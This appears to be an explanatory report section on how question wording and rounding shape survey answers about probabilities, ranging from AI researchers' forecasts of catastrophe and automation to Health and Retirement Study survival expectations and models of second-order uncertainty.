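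The gap between tasks and occupations is wider still. One group estimated when machines will be able to surpass human workers at every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. Those dates are 24 and 93 years after 2023. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The gap was more than 60 years in all three rounds.

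Grace and colleagues could not explain why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but they list several differences between the questions that might matter. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon or plumber may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would actually replace their workers, although the question was about when this would be feasible.

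These dates matter for any catastrophe question with a deadline, even though they aren't probabilities of catastrophe. A researcher who expects machines to surpass humans only in the next century has little reason to fear that they will wipe us out in this one. The dates also show that people with technical training can still be affected by how a question is framed.

Not every change in wording has an effect. ESPAI 2023 asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and some received a definition of that research with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The answers were practically the same (p = 0.56).

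### Asking what worries researchers most

The questions so far have all mentioned the catastrophe, but the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies by topic. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of replies, alignment and control for 4.0%, and humans losing agency or meaning for 1.0%, so at most 8.4% fell under any of these topics. The Centre presents this as a corrective to media coverage of extinction.

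A researcher can consistently put the risk of extinction at 10% and worry most about unemployment, because unemployment seems nearly certain to them and much closer. So the gap between these 3.4% and the roughly half of ESPAI respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 10% or more doesn't show that the ESPAI questions created the concern.

Open questions also produce low figures for topics that nobody thinks AI Impacts invented. In a closed question, 1,345 ESPAI respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve:

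| Topic | ESPAI: "substantial" or "extreme" concern | UCL: named as a main worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools (ESPAI); malicious use (UCL) | 73% | 10.6% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |

The topics don't match exactly, but the closed question gave figures about 7 to 19 times as high. If the 8.8% figure for false information is compatible with widespread concern, so is the 3.4% figure for extinction. The UCL figures do show that extinction isn't the first thing that comes to most researchers' minds.

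The samples differ too. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, its unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and its exclusion of about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but a low response rate is a fair concern. The UCL team acknowledges that sorting the replies by hand involved subjective judgement.

Rethink Priorities (2024) used an open question about likelihood instead of worry, asking 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Asking AI researchers the same question would be a fairer test of whether they think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted.

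### Answers in ranges

Some surveys ask people to choose a range instead of writing in a number. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They used ESPAI's most common direct question and offered seven answers: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

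The ranges could well have pushed answers upward. About three quarters of the ESPAI researchers gave answers that would fit into the lowest two options, while the other five options cover everything above 20%. Respondents often assume the middle of a scale is the normal answer, and here the middle option was "roughly a coin flip". The lowest option also covers everything from 4% down to one in a billion, and Kestin and Soares counted every answer in it as 2.5% when they calculated means.

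But we can't attribute the whole tenfold difference from ESPAI's median of 5% to the ranges. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares mention both factors, as well as the advances in AI since 2023. No comparison group answered the same question in a blank space, so we can't tell how much the ranges contributed.

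The before-and-after comparison is more informative, because the format stayed the same. After a talk and discussion lasting about an hour, 54 of the 89 chose the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic before, nine moved up. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two moved down. Those who moved may have been persuaded, or may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Newcomers' answers shifted much more easily than experts', which is another reason to be cautious about applying the public's "1 in X" results to experts.

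### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

A forecast of experts' opinions can also be mistaken for a forecast of AI progress. The first wave of LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report in late 2025 and also its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

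The two can be far apart. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and *b* the share that would see rapid progress even if it didn't happen. The share the expert should expect is

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the panel is never wrong (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0%), a forecast share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If the panel is less accurate (*a* = 80%, *b* = 20%), the same share means a probability of 5%. If the panel is reluctant to call anything rapid (*a* = 60%, *b* = 5%), it means a probability of 33%.

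The institute asked in this roundabout way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the panel's vote will be a definite number, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward the accurate ones. However, we don't know which question people answered. At least one respondent later admitted to giving a plain probability, and others probably did the same.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less than this still had to treat it as the slow case, which could make faster progress seem more ordinary. The researchers replied that "best match" also covers slower progress. The slow scenario may have caused *anchoring*, in which a number or description influences the answers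 that follow it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. Surveying the same panel repeatedly doesn't remove it, because the same description can bias answers in the same direction every time.

The reporting error matters for catastrophe forecasts when someone combines LEAP's conditional answers. The panel's median risk estimate for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Weighting these estimates requires a probability for each kind of progress, not a forecast of how panelists will vote.

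### Which effects are largest?

The table ranks the effects by the ratio between the two answers. It leaves out the Harvard ranges and the LEAP question, which have no comparable version.

| Change in the question | Answers | Ratio | Found in AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, or "1 in X" after examples | 2% and 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | No, only in the public |
| Closed or open question about concerns | 71–86% and 4–11% | 7 to 19 | Yes, but in separate surveys with different questions |
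| All occupations or all tasks | 93 and 24 years | 3.9 | Yes, though the meaning may differ |
| Fixed years or fixed probabilities | 34 and 17 years | 2 | Yes |
| Extinction or disempowerment alone, or "extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | Means of 16.2% and 9% | 1.8 | Yes, though the outcomes differ slightly |
| Loss of control or AI advances in general | Means of 19.4% and 16.2% | 1.2 | Yes |
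| Extra example in the definition of safety research | No detectable difference | 1 | No effect found |

Among AI researchers, the known effects of question wording on the probability of catastrophe itself are at most about twofold. An error of that size in either direction would put a reported 5% between 2.5% and 10%, which most readers of a headline would accept. A reduction as large as the one in the public survey would turn 5% into 1 in 12 million. A cheap experiment could largely settle which of these is closer to the truth. It would randomly assign AI researchers to the percentage form or the "1 in X" form, with and without the examples.

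## Why do people give round answers about lifespan and income, and what is lost?

Economists were studying round answers long before anyone asked AI researchers about extinction. The US Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews thousands of Americans aged 50 and over every two years. Since 1992 it has asked them how likely various events in their lives are, including the percent chance that they will live to 75 or more. Respondents answer an average of 11 to 21 such questions per interview and answer many of them again two years later, so researchers can learn how a particular person uses numbers. An ESPAI respondent answers only one direct question about extinction, which gives researchers much less evidence of how that person uses numbers.

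### How round are the answers?

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted the answers to every HRS question of this kind from 2002 to 2014. The table gives the percentages for five of those questions.

| Chance of... | 0% or 100% | 50% | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
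| Living to 75 or more | 20.4 | 21.9 | 39.0 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Income keeping up with inflation for five years | 22.6 | 19.6 | 38.5 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Moving to a nursing home | 42.6 | 12.0 | 26.8 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Mutual funds rising in value by next year | 9.3 | 24.7 | 37.8 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| Medical costs of $8,000 or more next year | 26.0 | 7.9 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

On the question about living to 75, 42% of responses were focal answers (0%, 50% or 100%), and nearly all responses were multiples of five. Most of the focal answers came from people who gave finer numbers on other questions, so they don't show that four in ten people think only in terms of "no", "maybe" and "yes". In the 2006 interviews, only about 4% of respondents used nothing except 0%, 50% and 100% across all their answers. Even if all of these people had been asked about living to 75, they would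 account for only about a quarter of the focal answers to that question.

### Asking for several points instead of one

A single probability reveals little about what someone expects to earn. For a 1997 paper, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski therefore asked people for several points on their distribution of possible incomes. Respondents gave the lowest and highest household income they thought possible for the coming year, then the percent chance that their income would fall below each of several amounts in that range. Dominitz and Manski fitted a log-normal curve to each person's answers. This curve has a long upper tail, as incomes usually do.

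Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of earning less than $20,000, 25% for less than $30,000, 50% for less than $40,000 and 85% for less than $60,000. The best-fitting log-normal curve comes within one percentage point of all four answers. From these round numbers we can estimate both the person's best guess, a median just under $40,000, and their uncertainty, with half of the probability between about $30,000 and $52,000.

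The curve is much less trustworthy outside the range of the questions. In this example it gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that income will fall below $10,000, but that number comes from the shape the economists chose. The person said only that this chance is at most 5%.

Dominitz and Manski observed that most of their respondents rounded to the nearest multiple of five, rather than to 0%, 50% or 100%. *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19* describes a survey in which people instead spread their probability over seven ranges of income growth. Multiples of 5 and 10 were common there too, but answers did not cluster at 50%. So the format seems to affect answers of 50% differently from other round answers.

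### Does 50% mean "I don't know"?

In 1990s surveys about the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, suspiciously many people answered 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, linked this excess to open-ended questions, where people supply a number themselves. The excess disappeared when people were given a scale marked with the possible answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin think some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday phrase for having no idea.

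Such answers distort the mean most when the event is rare. Suppose 80 people put a risk at 5% and 20 write 50% because they have no idea. The mean is 14%, almost three times the figure given by everyone who had an opinion, though the median is still 5%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked at ways of redistributing the excess 50s over the rest of the scale. In the example, giving the 20 people the same answers as the other 80 would lower the mean to 5%. But this assumes that people who don't know would, if pressed for a number, agree with those who think they do.

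In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely to choose "don't know" than those who gave other numbers. People with less education or weaker numerical skills were more likely to answer 50%, and their greater tendency not to know the chances mediated this link.

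The "don't know" numbers were also less valid. They correlated more weakly with age, illnesses and visits to specialists, all of which are related to a person's real chance of survival. Answers to surveys about extinction can't be tested this way, because everyone faces the same risk.

Many 50% answers are real probability estimates, though. In the 2014 HRS interviews, 34% of answers were 50% when the question was whether the stock market would rise over the next year, for which 50% is a sensible estimate. The share was 15% for a rise of at least 20%, and 18% for a fall of at least 20%. People who answer 50% to any unfamiliar question would have no reason to treat these questions differently.

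We can't take every answer of 0% literally either. Newsday reports on a Brookings Institution study of people who, nearly 25 years earlier, had estimated their chances of reaching 75. Seven percent had given themselves no chance, and almost half of that group reached 75.

### Rounding a clear belief, or reporting a vague one

Answers of 20%, 30% and 80% are also popular, which the bump at 50% does not explain. One explanation is rounding. A person may believe the chance is about 77% and answer 80% because it is easier, just as someone who earns $51,300 might tell a friend "about fifty thousand". Another is that the belief is imprecise. Someone may feel that the chance is between 70% and 90%, with no view on where, and pick 80% to represent the range. Some economists have proposed that people with imprecise beliefs report the value that seems most likely to them, which is called the modal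 response hypothesis.

The reason people round matters for survey design. A better question could get a more exact number from people who round to save effort, but people whose belief is vague have no more exact number to give, and asking them for decimals would only lead them to invent some.

The HRS data do not show which is more common. Giustinelli and colleagues found that how much people round varies somewhat between questions about health, personal finances and the economy, which suggests that rounding is not purely a personal habit. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less on all three subjects, and people over 80 rounded more. Better-educated people may know more, or they may just be more comfortable with numbers.

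Rounding can mislead anyone who compares respondents. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of two people who round to the nearest multiple of 25. If one believes that the chance of living past 75 is 40% and the other believes it is 60%, both answer 50%, and the 20-point difference disappears. If their beliefs are 37% and 38%, one answers 25% and the other 50%, so a one-point difference looks like 25 points.

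### How to turn an answer into an interval

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, developed a way to allow for rounding without first settling why people do it. The method treats each answer as a range of possible beliefs and uses the person's other answers to decide how wide the range should be:

1. Gather every probability the person gave in the survey, whatever the topic.
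2. Infer how the person rounds. If all the answers are multiples of 10 and at least one is something other than 0%, 50% or 100%, assume rounding to the nearest 10. If some answers are multiples of 5 but not of 10, and none is finer, assume rounding to the nearest 5. If the person used only 0%, 50% and 100%, assume rounding to the nearest 50.
3. Replace each answer with an interval that extends half a rounding step in both directions, without going below 0% or above 100%.
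4. Average the lower ends of everyone's intervals, then the upper ends. If the intervals are right, the average belief lies between these two numbers.

Suppose someone answers 5% to the question we care about and 15%, 40% and 85% to others. All four answers are multiples of 5, but some are not multiples of 10, so this person rounds to the nearest 5%. Their answer of 5% therefore stands for any belief from 2.5% to 7.5%. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) applies the same arithmetic to income growth. If people who round to the nearest 5% say they expect 5% income growth, we know only that they expect growth of 2.5% to 7.5%.

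The calculation for a group of five invented people looks like this:

| Person | Answer | Other answers | Rounds to nearest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15%, 40%, 85% | 5 | 2.5–7.5% |
| B | 50% | 20%, 70%, 90% | 10 | 45–55% |
| C | 50% | 0%, 50%, 100% | 50 | 25–75% |
| D | 80% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10 | 75–85% |
| E | 100% | 0%, 35%, 95% | 5 | 97.5–100% |

The mean of the answers is 57%. The lower ends of the intervals average 49% and the upper ends average 64.5%, so the mean belief could be anywhere between 49% and 64.5%. B and C gave the same answer, but C's interval is five times as wide because C has shown no sign of using finer numbers. If a sixth person refuses to answer, their interval is 0–100%, and the bounds on the mean widen to about 41% and 70%.

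The bounds show how far off the ordinary mean could be in the worst case, where everyone's rounding errs in the same direction. If people round up about as often as they round down, most of the errors cancel and the mean is close to the truth.

These intervals can be wide in real data. Giustinelli and colleagues used a later version of the method to list interval widths for the 2014 answers about living to 75. The most common width was 10 points (43% of respondents), followed by 5 points (28%), but 8% had an interval of 50 points and 3% had one covering the whole scale. The average width is about 14 points, so the bounds on the mean are also about 14 points apart. With 8,084 respondents, the standard error of the mean is at most 0.6 points. Uncertainty about rounding is therefore much larger than the sampling error, and interviewing more people would not reduce it.

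The method is weakest on answers of 50%. Someone who uses multiples of 5 elsewhere and answers 50% on a given question gets an interval of 47.5–52.5%. If the person meant "I have no idea", the right interval is closer to 0–100%. Most people who give focal answers use finer numbers on other questions, so this mistake could be common. Combining the intervals with a follow-up question about what people meant by 50% would help.

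The method also works only if rounding is a fairly stable habit. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven groups by how finely they answered twelve questions, and found that between 41% and 44% were in the same group two years later. They call this stability remarkable, but most people fall into the two largest groups. Judging by the groups' sizes in 2010 and 2012, about 32% would have matched by chance, compared with the 44% who did. So people do have a rounding habit, but answers from one interview measure it only roughly, because one unusually fine answer can move a person to another group.

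Replacing a rounded answer with an interval that correctly captures the respondent's belief would not remove any bias in that belief. According to *Who can predict their own demise?*, respondents underestimated their chances of survival by almost nine percentage points on average, and their prediction errors were larger than if everyone had answered 50%.

### Finer answers near 0% and 100%

Giustinelli and colleagues combined seven rounds of interviews to get an average of 107 answers per person. They first examined 100 people chosen at random and noticed that many used finer numbers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. In the full sample, about half of all respondents did this, and only about 5% did the opposite. People also used 25% and 75% more often than most other numbers ending in 5, perhaps because they think of them as "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".

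The later method therefore infers one rounding habit for answers from 25% to 75% and another for answers below 25% or above 75%. It also generally requires at least two fine answers before classifying someone as a fine rounder. This makes some intervals less informative than they could be, but reduces the risk that an interval is too narrow to include the person's true belief.

For example, suppose a person answers four questions about their finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. Manski and Molinari's original method would treat all four answers as rounded to the nearest 5. The later method treats only the answers near the ends of the scale, 5% and 85%, that way. It treats the two in the middle, 30% and 60%, as rounded to the nearest 10, because both are multiples of 10. The 5% still becomes 2.5–7.5%, but the 30% becomes 25–35% instead of 27.5–32.5%.

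People seem to take more care with small numbers, which is partly good news for surveys about unlikely events. In the table of HRS answers, the question about very high medical costs has the largest share of numbers that are not multiples of five, and nearly all of those numbers are below 25% or above 75%. But small probabilities also need finer rounding to be equally informative. The top of the interval 2.5–7.5% is three times the bottom, while the top of 45–55% is only about 1.2 times the bottom. An answer of 0% from someone who rounds to the nearest 5 is even vaguer, because it could mean anything from impossible to 1 in 40.

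For people who use whole percentages near 0% or 100%, the method treats those answers, such as 1%, as exact. This makes little difference for questions about living to 75, but it would matter for a risk that many people put far below 1%.

### How much accuracy do rounded forecasts lose?

Rounding loses useful information only if the finer number contained some. We can check this for forecasts whose outcomes are now known. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The project called the best 2% of participants each year superforecasters.

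These volunteers gave much more precise numbers than the HRS respondents. Of their forecasts, 49% were multiples of 10, 25% were other multiples of 5, and about a quarter were neither. On the HRS question about living to 75, 1.4% of answers were not multiples of 5.

Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the probability scale into two, three or seven equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the scores. Seven categories roughly match the verbal scales that US intelligence analysts use, which have terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". The table shows how much worse the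 scores became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven values, untrained forecasters lost almost no accuracy. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 leaves eleven values, so it would presumably reduce their accuracy even less. Superforecasters lost much more, but the percentage losses exaggerate the difference because their scores were already so good. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score (the squared error) is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of the seven categories, raises the score to 0.0051, almost 13 times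 as high. That increase is still tiny compared with the score of 0.36 for a 60% forecast of an event that doesn't happen.

The lowest category, forecasts below about 14%, is the most relevant to catastrophe surveys. Rounding everything in it to about 7% made the superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, it made the median score 0.5% better but the average score 3.4% worse. When Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the whole group's median score by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who wrote 1% or 2% would have scored as well or better with 7%.

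They also estimated how many categories each person could use before finer distinctions stopped detectably improving accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, or one category for every nine percentage points. With that many categories, an answer can carry at most about 3.5 bits, roughly half the maximum for whole percentages. The estimate of 11.3 is cautious, because small gains in accuracy are hard to detect in a limited number of forecasts. It is also an average over the whole scale, and the superforecasters benefited most from precision near the ends.

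After accounting for overall accuracy and effort, Friedman and colleagues found that people who avoided multiples of 10 gained no more from precision than people who favored them. Education and numerical ability made no clear difference either. Working in a team and an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, both of which the project assigned at random, did increase the gain. People who answered more questions also gained more from precision, although having more forecasts makes a gain easier to detect. A survey answer of 7% is therefore not necessarily better informed than an answer of 5% or 10%.

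The tournament's forecasts covered an average of only 76 days. Precision improved accuracy at every horizon, but no question ran for decades. Like the untrained forecasters, AI researchers surveyed about extinction have no record of resolved forecasts on the subject. The tournament gives little reason to think that their answers lose much accuracy when they round a belief of 4% or 6% to 5%.

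## How does a model of second-order uncertainty interpret an answer?

Manski and Molinari's rounding method usually interprets an answer of 50% as a belief somewhere near 50%. Robert Willis, an economist at the University of Michigan, and several co-authors think many people who answer 50% hold no such belief. Someone may lean towards a much lower number but say 50% because they are very unsure of it.

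Lillard and Willis proposed in *Cognition and Wealth* (2001) that people answer with whichever probability seems most likely to them. In *Estimating Knightian Uncertainty from Survival Probability Questions on the HRS* (2004), Hill, Perry and Willis built a statistical model on this idea, which they called the modal response hypothesis. Hudomiet and Willis developed the fullest version of the model in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (2012) and compared its results with actual deaths. All three papers use answers from the HRS.

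### Uncertainty about a probability

Imagine two coins. You have tossed the first a thousand times, and it landed heads about half the time. The second is visibly bent, and you have never tossed it. You might put the chance of heads at 50% for both, but 30% or 70% would also seem plausible for the bent one. Economists describe this *second-order uncertainty* with a curve, g(p), which shows how plausible a person finds each probability p between 0% and 100%. The curve is a narrow spike at 50% for the first coin and a broad hill for the bent one.

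The curve has an average (its mean) and a highest point (its mode). Standard decision theory uses the mean. But HRS respondents take only about 15 seconds per question, and Hill and colleagues argue that naming the most plausible value is easier than averaging over all possible values.

Hudomiet and Willis add a second reason. Suppose someone starts with no idea of their chance of reaching 80, so that every probability seems equally plausible. They then think of people like themselves, of whom α − 1 reached 80 and β − 1 did not. Bayes' rule turns this evidence into a *beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β):

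g(p) is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

mean = α / (α + β)

mode = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

If seven of these people reached 80 and three did not, the distribution is Beta(8, 4). Its mean is 67% and its mode is 70%, which is the share who reached 80. A person who counts instead of using Bayes' rule will therefore report the mode.

### From a belief to an answer

The sum n = α + β measures how precise the belief is. The larger n is, the narrower the curve. Hudomiet and Willis use these rules to turn a belief into an answer:

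| α | β | Shape of the curve | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | One peak between 0% and 100% | The mode, possibly rounded |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Highest at 0% | 0% |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Highest at 100% | 100% |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | U-shaped, with peaks at both ends | 50% |

For the last rule, Hudomiet and Willis assume that someone whose belief is vague enough to produce a U-shaped curve says "50" to mean "God only knows". The rule does not follow from the idea that people report the mode, because a U-shaped curve is low in the middle.

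Writing μ for the mean, we can rearrange the formula for the mode:

mode = μ − (1 − 2μ) / (n − 2)

When the mean is below 50%, the answer is lower than the mean, and the gap grows as the belief becomes less precise. The answer falls to 0% once n drops to 1/μ. People must therefore be very sure of a small probability to report anything above 0%. A person whose mean is 10% needs an n of more than 10, and a person whose mean is 1% needs an n of more than 100. If n is below 1, both α and β are below 1, and the answer is 50% whatever the mean.

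### Four people with the same average belief

Consider four people whose beliefs all have a mean of 10%:

| Person | Belief | n | Standard deviation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(5, 45) | 50 | 4 points | 8.3% |
| B | Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 7 points | 5.6% |
| C | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 5 | 12 points | 0% |
| D | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 21 points | 50% |

The mean of the four answers is 16% and the median is 7%. Neither is 10%, even though these people agree on average and differ only in how sure they are. Without D, the mean would be 4.6%, so a survey result can be too high or too low depending on how many people are as unsure as D. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, not fitted to data about AI.

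Person D puts a weight of 62% on the probability being below 1%, and only 1.4% on its being above 90%. The curve rises sharply near 100%, but the peak is so thin that it contains almost none of the weight. It is hard to see why D would answer 50%.

Lillard and Willis's original rule gives a different result. They expected people to answer 50% only when they can't tell which of the two peaks is larger, and to report the end of the scale with the larger peak when it is much larger. D would then answer 0%, and the four answers would have a mean of 3.5% and a median of 2.8%. This small change in one assumption moves the survey mean from well above the shared belief to about a third of it.

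### How to estimate a belief from one answer

Hudomiet and Willis used the answers of 13,038 people in the 2002 HRS who estimated their chances of reaching a target age between 80 and 100. Each person gave one answer, which isn't enough to determine both the mean and the precision of their belief. The model therefore estimates how means and precision vary across the population, and which characteristics are associated with each.

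For the mean, they used the Gompertz curve, a standard description of human mortality in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age. The chance of living from age a to age t is

S(a, t) = exp(−γ₀ × [exp(γ₁t) − exp(γ₁a)])

Here γ₁ sets how fast the risk rises with age and is the same for everyone. The other parameter, γ₀, is a person's frailty. It follows a gamma distribution across people, a flexible curve for positive quantities, whose scale depends on characteristics such as sex, education, smoking and health. The model also accounts for frail people dying sooner, which leaves hardier people among the older respondents. Each person's S(a, t) is the mean μ of their belief.

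For the precision, they assumed

ln(n) = a weighted sum of the person's characteristics + u

where u is a normally distributed term for everything unobserved.

A computer then searches for the parameter values under which the 13,038 answers would be most probable. Since nobody observes n, the program draws many random values of it for each person and averages the results. How quickly answers fall with age determines the estimate of γ₁, and the level and spread of the answers determine the distribution of frailty. The answers of 0%, 50% and 100% determine the precision. Many such answers imply that many people have a low n, and a mixture of all three implies that n varies widely.

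The typical respondent was quite unsure. In the simplest version of the model, the median chance of living from 50 to 80 was 47% and the median n was 7.2, which together give a curve with a standard deviation of 17 points. A quarter of respondents had an n of 1.6 or less, so they could only answer 0%, 50% or 100%. Another quarter had an n above 33, which means their beliefs were fairly precise.

These estimates also imply that about 19% of respondents had an n below 1 and would have answered 50% to any survival question. About 25% of all answers were 50%, so roughly three quarters of those 50% answers would reflect ignorance. This is similar to an independent figure from later rounds, when interviewers asked people who had answered 50% whether living and dying were about equally likely or whether they were "just unsure". About two thirds chose "just unsure".

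The check does not tell us what those people believe on average. Hudomiet and Willis note that the data contain little information about the shape of beliefs when n is below 1, and that perhaps nobody has a U-shaped belief. The unsure people might all have flat curves, on which every probability is equally plausible. The mean of a flat curve is 50%, so their answers would report that mean accurately. In the model, by contrast, their mean is what people of the same age, health and so on tend to believe. For a rare event, the choice between these two interpretations could affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

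### Comparison with actual deaths

By 2010, 23% of the sample had died. Hudomiet and Willis used their estimates to calculate, for each age, the average chance people in 2002 believed they had of living another eight years. They compared this with the share who did. The two matched well up to about age 84, but the oldest respondents were far too optimistic. About 20% of 90-year-olds lived another eight years, while the model estimates that they believed their chance was 45% on average.

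They also fitted a simpler model, in which people report the mean of their belief and may round it. This model did about as well as the modal model at younger ages but gave 55% at age 90. The modal model reduced the error at that age from 35 points to 25 by treating many answers of 50% as "don't know", which stops them from pulling up the average at ages where few people survive.

The modal model also fits the answers much better. The two models' likelihoods imply that a typical answer is about 2.3 times as probable under the modal model as under the simpler one. Simulated answers from the modal model cluster at 0%, 50% and 100% much as the real ones do, while those from the simpler model do not. This is a weak test, however, because the simpler model has no mechanism that could produce the clusters. Hudomiet and Willis acknowledge that Manski and Molinari's rounding method, or a model with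 a separate equation for focal answers, might fit equally well, but they did not make that comparison.

The modal model's estimates of what affects survival are also generally closer to reality, though often still far off. Smoking lowered the actual chance of living from 75 to 95 by 12.8 points. It lowered respondents' believed chance by 3.5 points according to the modal model and 2.1 according to the simpler one. Respondents gave too much weight to their parents' lifespans. For every ten years that a same-sex parent lived beyond the respondent's current age, the actual chance of living from 55 to 75 rose by 1.6 points, but the believed chance rose by 4.2.

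All of these comparisons test the mean of people's beliefs. Death records cannot show how sure a person was when they put their own chance at 47%, so the model's main output, its estimates of precision, remains unchecked.

### Who was less certain?

Hudomiet and Willis found less precise beliefs among women, people with less education, people who had ever smoked, and people whose health had recently declined from excellent or very good to good. People in poor health in both 2000 and 2002 had more precise beliefs than people in excellent health, and older people had more precise beliefs than younger ones.

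Four more years of education is associated with an n about 24% higher, and women's n is about 15% lower than men's. These differences are small compared with the unexplained variation, where one standard deviation changes n by a factor of more than eight. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how certain someone is from their sex and education.

Some of these results also reverse in the earlier version of the model, which Hill and colleagues fitted to the same 2002 round of the survey. They described beliefs with a different family of curves and used a somewhat different list of characteristics. In their estimates, people in poor health in both years were less certain. Older people were also less certain, until Hill and colleagues accounted for how often each person gave focal answers to other questions. Men and women did not differ clearly. In both versions, people with less education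 were less certain, as were those whose health had slipped from excellent or very good to good. A finding about who is uncertain is too fragile to rely on if modest changes to the model reverse it.

### Do people really report the mode?

None of these papers reports observing anyone choose the mode. Hill and colleagues say they take the hypothesis as given, and defend it with the economist Milton Friedman's example of an expert billiard player who knows no physics but plays as if calculating angles and forces. Similarly, people might answer as if they had found the highest point of a curve. This defense works only if the model predicts answers well, and better than rival models do.

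Lillard and Willis tested the hypothesis on a warm-up question about the chance that tomorrow will be sunny. They grouped respondents by area and month of interview, so that the chance of sun varied between groups for reasons unrelated to respondents' certainty. As a group's average answer rose, answers of 0% became rarer and answers of 100% more common, while answers of 50% and non-focal answers were most common in groups with averages in the middle of the range. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but rounding would also produce it, because people who round coarsely will say 0% where it is usually cloudy, 50% where the weather is mixed and 100% where it is usually sunny.

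Survival data provide stronger evidence. Hill and colleagues report an analysis by Willis of people over 70 who were surveyed in 1993 and followed up in 1995. Those who had given themselves a 0% chance of reaching the target age were 13 percentage points more likely to be alive than those who had given a very low number above zero. If the people who said 0% were only rounding down from 1% or 2%, they should have been the least likely to survive. The result fits people like C, who say 0% because they are unsure.

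Lillard and Willis expected people with vague beliefs to avoid financial risk. They found that households that gave more non-focal answers kept slightly more of their wealth in risky assets (27.7% for households one standard deviation above the average in non-focal answers, against 25.6% for those one standard deviation below). The wealth of households with more non-focal answers also grew faster, but accounting for education halved this association. Focal answers may partly reflect less skill with numbers and money, as well as vague beliefs.

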